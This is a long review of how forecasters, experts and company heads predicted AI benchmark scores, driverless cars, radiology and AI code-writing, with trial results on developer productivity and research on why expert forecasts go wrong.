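Many recent forecasts concern benchmarks, which are sets of tasks used to score AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had created MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, started a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money. At the time, the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Google published a result of 50.3% on that day, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting: one year in*. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

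The forecasters also underestimated results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected. Progress was a little slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which measures whether a system can still recognise pictures altered to fool it.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range a forecaster could give, which may have made the crowd look more certain than it was. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that a wider range might have included the actual result for MMLU but very probably not the one for MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, for a forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

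Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecasts for MATH surprisingly high. He thought the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse, though he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. His forecasts for 2023 were much better. The results were at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, according to *AI forecasting: two years in*, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU.

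The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions about politics and world events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and contests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

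| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended heavily on rapid improvement in language models (systems trained on large amounts of text), so the missed forecasts don't count as four separate failures. The forecasters expected far more progress than occurred in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

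### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some forecasters did expect the pace of the past two years. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on their forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
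| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too high on one and clearly too low on two. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' usefulness for making chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. They were not typical experts, since most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also had help on two of the benchmarks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath around the time of the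 survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. The experts also disagree widely, so the median forecast is not a consensus.

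In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The 14% forecast was equivalent to solving about two problems. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that programming ability is five years ahead of what they expected.

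The panel's forecasts of task length, a better measure, follow a similar pattern. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model's success rate drops below a given level. At an 80% success rate, the best figure was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

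Even people who follow AI full time have underestimated its progress this year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks that AI could complete already seemed clearly too low. Another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026, looked wrong at first, but on closer inspection the outcome seemed ambiguous.

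The newest comparison of whole groups is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd also grades his own forecast from March 2025 and says it was too slow. If he is right, an outsider who heavily discounted the company heads' forecasts, as their predecessors' record would suggest, would have been further off than they were.

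### What sceptics said about language models

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, however powerful the model became. He thought no text explained this. Within about a year and a half, OpenAI's chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object. LeCun's broader claim, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no deadline and has not been disproved.

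Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, did better with a narrower forecast. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make fluent false statements. OpenAI acknowledged that fault when it released the model three months later.

Forecasting itself has provided a test with dates attached. In 2025 Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, then found superforecasters still ahead of the best language model by a modest margin. That summer Robert de Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew the claim a year later. He still thinks it was probably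 true when he made it, but now considers AI systems close to top human performance, as he explains in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (He works with a company that builds such systems.)

Two weeks after he wrote that, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which has hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also cites a July analysis in which AI systems matched superforecasters. Cowen's forecast looks right, and Silver seems to have greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

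It is still unclear how general the result is. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* puts professional forecasters ahead of individual AI systems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the questions on the main benchmark have known answers so far, and that most of those looked only a short way ahead. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but nobody has yet shown that they do so on conditional ones, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. A sceptic who had limited his claim to conditional questions would therefore not yet have been proved wrong.

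### Does an early score mean an early ability?

Most of these forecasts were about scores, and a score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. If the questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have learned them in training, which researchers call contamination. Developers also work hardest on the tests that people watch. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score.

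Faulty questions can also have the opposite effect, making a forecast look too optimistic. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped near 81% in 2025 when forecasters had expected 88%, and doubted that bad questions were the reason. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that repaired the software correctly every time might therefore have scored less than 84%, so the forecasters may have judged the models' ability correctly and still overestimated the score. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so the benchmark could overstate or understate a model's ability.

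The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but that test had faults too. Epoch AI, which runs it, issued a corrected version in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so the forecast's accuracy may be partly luck.

Contamination cannot explain the whole pattern, though. The olympiad sets new problems every year, so no model could have learned the 2025 answers in advance, and AI's success there was the outcome the tournament's forecasters considered least likely. LiveCodeBench Pro also changes its problems, and the Metaculus Cup's questions are about events that haven't happened yet. AI beat many people's expectations on all of these as well as on the older, fixed tests. Gold-medal performance at the olympiad makes it hard to believe that the jump on MATH three years earlier, in 2022, was a quirk of one benchmark.

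RE-Bench is a clean test but a narrow one. Its research problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while researchers at an AI company run many jobs at once on millions of lines of code. Epoch AI therefore warns that a high score does not mean AI can do research unaided. Someone who correctly forecast the RE-Bench score of 1.1 may still be wrong about how soon AI will replace researchers.

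The benchmark record supports the claim that experts have often underestimated particular abilities, especially in mathematics and programming. Progress has been too uneven to show that they have underestimated AI in general. Alexander found almost no correlation between the tasks the 2022 panel expected AI to master first and the ones it did master. In 2016 the researchers expected a program to beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds within about three years, but to take more than forty to do publishable mathematics. Seven years later no program had beaten the best Angry Birds players, and de Neufville notes that by 2026 language models were solving important open problems in mathematics.

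## Forecasts about when AI would be in use and what it would change

A high benchmark score shows that a system can do a task at least some of the time. People rely on a system only when it succeeds often enough, someone takes responsibility for its mistakes, and using it, including checking its output, costs less than the old way of working. Meeting those conditions can take years after the ability appears. A forecast of when people will use AI, or what it will change, can therefore be wrong even if the forecaster was right about what AI would be able to do.

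### Why a good demonstration is not enough

Suppose a job has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. The system's chance of finishing the job is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

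All three systems look good in a ten-step demonstration. But the weakest would have to cut its error rate from one step in 100 to one in 10,000 to finish the 100-step job 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody can repair them. If a system has a 99% success rate per step but detects and fixes nine out of ten of its own mistakes, the rate rises to 99.9%, and the system finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Programmers can run tests and undo a bad change, but a collision can't be undone, which is one reason to expect AI to spread faster in programming than in driving.

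Proving that a system is reliable also takes time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The benchmark was the US rate at the time, about 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles.

### Driverless cars

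In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have large numbers of fully autonomous cars, with no steering wheels or pedals, working in ride services by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019.

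All three companies missed their dates. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco that year. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

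Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made the longest series of dated promises.

| When Musk said it | What he expected | Deadline | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About two years | Drivers had to supervise |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |
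| January 2022 | Self-driving software safer than a person | End of 2022 | Drivers had to supervise |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population, if regulators agreed | End of 2025 | Small services, with Tesla employees in the cars |

Tesla had cars on the road throughout these years and collected data from them, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain the failed forecasts. The software improved from year to year, and someone who watched it make increasingly long trips without help could easily think the driver would soon be unnecessary, even though errors still had to become many times rarer. Musk also had a commercial reason for optimism, because Tesla was charging customers thousands of dollars for software it said would eventually drive the car unaided. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January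 2026 it started offering some rides there with no employee on board.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. If that small area counts, Brin's forecast was three years too early. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and the Chinese company Baidu had reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025 and had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, a comparison of deaths would need more than twice that distance, but serious injuries are more common and can be compared over fewer miles.

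Driverless taxis now exist, so anyone who concluded from the missed deadlines that the technology would never work was also wrong. But driverless taxis are still a small part of transport. In the third quarter of 2025, Uber's customers took about 270 million trips a week worldwide, including deliveries, which is more than 600 times as many as Waymo's. Lyft's forecast of wide use was much further off than Brin's forecast.

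### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in November 2021, and the ten-year deadline falls in November 2026.

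Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016, although its radiology department was using AI widely. According to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in Works in Progress, American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body for the profession, counted about 37,500 radiologists treating patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme, in 2023. It expected about 26% more by 2055 even if the number of training places did not grow.

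In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of the 572 respondents said they used AI, compared with 20% in 2018. Some results from using AI are impressive. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, researchers compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each image, with screening in which AI sorted the images and marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists detected 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings.

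Hinton was at least partly right about AI's ability, but his advice depended on more than that. Most tools look for one or a few conditions in one kind of image, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Doctors may also order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper or faster, so hospitals may need as many radiologists as before. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious, because some medical systems that did well in tests have disappointed in clinics.

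If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, the harm would have begun to appear in the early 2020s, because radiology training in the United States usually takes about five years after medical school. Hospitals were already short of radiologists by then. A halt in training is hard to reverse quickly, so a forecaster who recommends one needs to be right about demand and working practice as well as image recognition.

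### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his best-known short-term forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. According to the Council's transcript, he said AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

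The deadline was therefore September 2025 at the latest. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's code, he was clearly wrong. A study in Science estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that American programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024 (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). In a survey by the software company Sonar, technology workers estimated that AI wrote or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*).

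A more generous reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. In autumn 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams but "not uniformly". Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim. Redwood, which studies risks from advanced AI, put the average nearer 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared code. It thought the share was probably closer to 90% counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

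The reported shares then rose quickly. In January 2026, according to Nolan, an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, while Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code* collects many of the figures other companies have published, but those companies do not all count the same thing.

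| Company | Share it attributes to AI | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged into its shared code |
| Anthropic | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| Google | 75% | New code, which engineers then review |
| Snap | More than 65% | New code |
| Chime | 84% | Code in its products that AI helped to write |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30% | Code in its repositories and some projects |

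Google's head, Sundar Pichai, gave the company's 75% figure in April 2026. It had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Anthropic considers its own figure of 80% conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. The true share of merged code at Anthropic may therefore have reached 90% by May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast.

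Amodei's forecast was right by September 2025 on the reading most favourable to him. It was late if applied to merged code at Anthropic, but probably by months rather than years. Redwood took "three to six months" to mean roughly a 65% chance within six months, so the miss alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. Redwood objected more to Amodei claiming success afterwards, when he had an interest in making AI progress look fast.

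The forecast also matters less than it seemed to. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, Amodei called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". He said people had mistaken his forecast for a prediction that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He added that AI might write every line before it could do all of a software engineer's tasks, such as testing features and setting up computers, and that even once it could, engineers might find other work. He estimated that AI programming tools were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

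AI can write a very large share of the code and still produce a speed-up that small. Suppose that writing code is a fifth of the work of developing an AI model, and AI does 90% of the writing instantly. The job then takes 82% as long as before, which makes it about 22% faster. The parts of a process that have not sped up come to determine how long the whole takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of the code became a new bottleneck. It also says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

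### A trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial to find out how AI tools affected the time programmers took on real tasks. They worked at METR, which also measures how long a task AI can complete. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, but many of them used artificial exercises or counted lines of code, which can grow without any more work getting done.

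Sixteen developers took part between February and June 2025. They worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to) that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers could use any AI tools on 136 tasks and none on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

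METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy.

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured slowdown has a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so its size is quite uncertain, but even the low end is far from what anyone predicted. Random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Without the correction, the gap was 34%.

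The developers could tell which tasks would take long, since their estimates correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and they did so again after months of using the tools on their own work, which counts against the claim that real use corrects errors. They could see how long each task took but not how long it would have taken without AI, so it took a randomised comparison to reveal the error.

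Becker and colleagues examined about twenty possible causes and found some evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and so may have used it where it did not help. They knew their projects very well, so the AI had less to add. The projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. In separate tests, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own) often wrote code that met a task's main requirement but left out documentation or important tests. Such code might pass a benchmark but would not meet the project's standards.

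The sixteen participants were experts working on familiar code, so they were not typical programmers. The paper says that people who start new projects or work on unfamiliar code may gain a lot from AI. The tasks may also have been unusual. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

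That problem nearly ruined the follow-up, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

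METR itself calls these figures an unreliable guide. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Some worked on other things while an AI agent was running, and then could not say how long the task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. However, it calls its data only "very weak evidence" of the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimated a 20% speed-up using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large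 effects.

Self-reported gains are much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The difference may arise because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

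The 2025 result is out of date as a measure of today's tools, and the follow-up is too weak to replace it. The 2025 finding about forecasts is more durable. Economists, machine learning experts and the people doing the work all expected AI to help, but it hindered the work. In the same year, many forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks.

### Does AI spread slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known general explanation of the delay between AI gaining an ability and people using it. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve within months. Products take longer because developers have to make them reliable enough for particular jobs, and adoption can take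 decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged their buildings and workforce around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and users demand evidence that takes time to collect. Driverless cars and radiology both fit this account well.

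They also doubt that chatbots have spread unusually fast. In a survey from August 2024, about 40% of American adults said they used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). But people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, so counting users overstated its importance.

Programming in 2026 is the strongest evidence against these forecasts, because companies are paying for AI and using it heavily. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, with another few billion added in January 2026. Rojas (2026) wrote in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that the market for AI programming tools had barely existed two years before. Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that customers' direct use of Google's models had risen from 10 billion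 to 16 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute in one quarter. According to Anthropic, programmers saved about a billion sets of changes on GitHub in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 they and their AI agents were saving 275 million a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that programming is about the easiest case there is. Programmers can install a tool themselves, their work is already text on a computer, and they can quickly test whether most of it runs. No regulator has to approve each change. Narayanan and Kapoor can also point out that spending and output are not the same as benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individuals were getting more done by May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

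Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology but not instantly, because a large company has to get approval from its lawyers, satisfy its security staff and train thousands of people. He says start-ups adopt new tools many months before big firms do. The delay he describes is months or a few years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has admitted that he misjudged both business adoption and the effect on jobs.

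Patel doubts that slow adoption explains much. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee is expensive, may be bad at the job and takes months to learn it. An AI system could read all of a company's files in minutes. If firms still prefer the person, he thinks the system must lack some ability the job needs, such as learning from experience. He still pays people to do simple text tasks, like choosing clips from a transcript, because models do them fairly well but do not improve with his corrections as an employee would.

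If Patel is right, adoption looks slow partly because models lack an ability that benchmarks fail to measure, and use could spread very quickly once developers supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that better models alone will not speed up adoption much. The three cases partly support both views. Better tools greatly sped up adoption in programming, where users could judge the results themselves. But Waymo took more than five years to go from its first public driverless rides to 400,000 a week, and hospitals still employ radiologists for work that no image-reading tool does.

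## Why experts misjudge the pace of AI

Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become chess champion thirty years before one did, while the professional forecasters of 2021 predicted that a score above 50% on the MATH benchmark would come three years later than it did. An explanation of why experts misjudge AI has to cover errors in both directions, but most proposed causes explain errors in only one. Experts' excitement, for instance, does not explain why an astrophysicist thought Go might take computers a century.

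Lack of feedback needs the closest look, because the argument for early deployment depends on its being a main cause of the failures.

### The nature of the task

Psychologists used to disagree about how good experts are. Cognitive scientists found them better than novices at nearly everything in their field, while decision researchers kept finding serious errors. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that each group was right about the experts it had studied. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same, and decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies, so an expert who is strong in all of these can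 still judge badly if the task is unsuitable.

Armstrong and Sotala used Shanteau's work and later research to list task conditions that help experts. They applied the list to forecasts of human-level AI, and the table extends it to benchmark forecasts.

| Condition that helps experts | Date of human-level AI | Next year's benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| The thing they judge does not change | No | Partly; the questions stay the same but the systems change |
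| They judge things, not behaviour | Unclear | Unclear |
| They agree on what they are judging | No | Yes |
| The problem is fairly predictable | No | Partly |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | No | Yes |
| Feedback is available | Almost none | Yes, within a year |
| Objective analysis is possible | Rarely | Yes |
| They can split the problem into parts | Possible, but many do not | Partly |
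| Decision aids are common | No | Partly; past scores show a trend |

Benchmark forecasts meet many more of these conditions, but they have often been far off too. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also warns against assuming that experts predict everything badly. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, and chemists can predict the outcomes of many reactions. Forecasts of human-level AI seem to be among the harder cases, but AI Impacts had not investigated how much each condition matters.

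The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition fails, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect a dangerous infection before a blood test did, from signs they could not at first describe. They had learned these signs by seeing many sick babies. Experts forecasting when human-level AI will arrive have had no such chance to learn, because nobody has seen it happen.

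Feedback can improve forecasts only if progress follows a pattern that forecasters can learn. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well. Release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, and the textbook forecast that computers would win at chess in 1997 extended a steady trend. Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem. McCarthy thought AI needed insight. In a 1977 article that Muehlhauser found, McCarthy joked that AI would take nearly two Einsteins and about a third of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first. He expected it to take between five and 500 years. If McCarthy was right that AI needed insight, even excellent feedback on past progress would not have narrowed that range much.

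Clear feedback can also fail to reduce confidence. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. The statistics were still useful because they gave him a reason to distrust the feeling.

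Experts are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied. This is probably because the clinicians, unlike the formulas, judged similar cases differently on different occasions. AI researchers may have the same problem. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Shannon in 1961 as confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years, but in 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they would give a reader very different expectations. Such inconsistency makes forecasts vary more without making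 them too early or too late on average.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts they attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than other people at predicting when AI would reach human level, and that newer forecasts probably had the same biases as the failed ones.

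The comparison of experts with non-experts is based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. The column for how each person had reached the forecast labeled 62 entries "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert who gave no further reasons, or a non-expert who relied on experts. The other 33 entries thus included experts who had offered a model or an argument. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. AI Impacts therefore says the finding about experts and non-experts is in doubt.

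In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but stood by the wider conclusion. He pointed out that experts still disagreed widely, that many of their forecasts had failed, and that research on expertise gave reasons to expect this. Regardless of how the forecasters are grouped, 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) fell in the 16-to-25-year range. Armstrong then re-sorted a version of the data by occupation.

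| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

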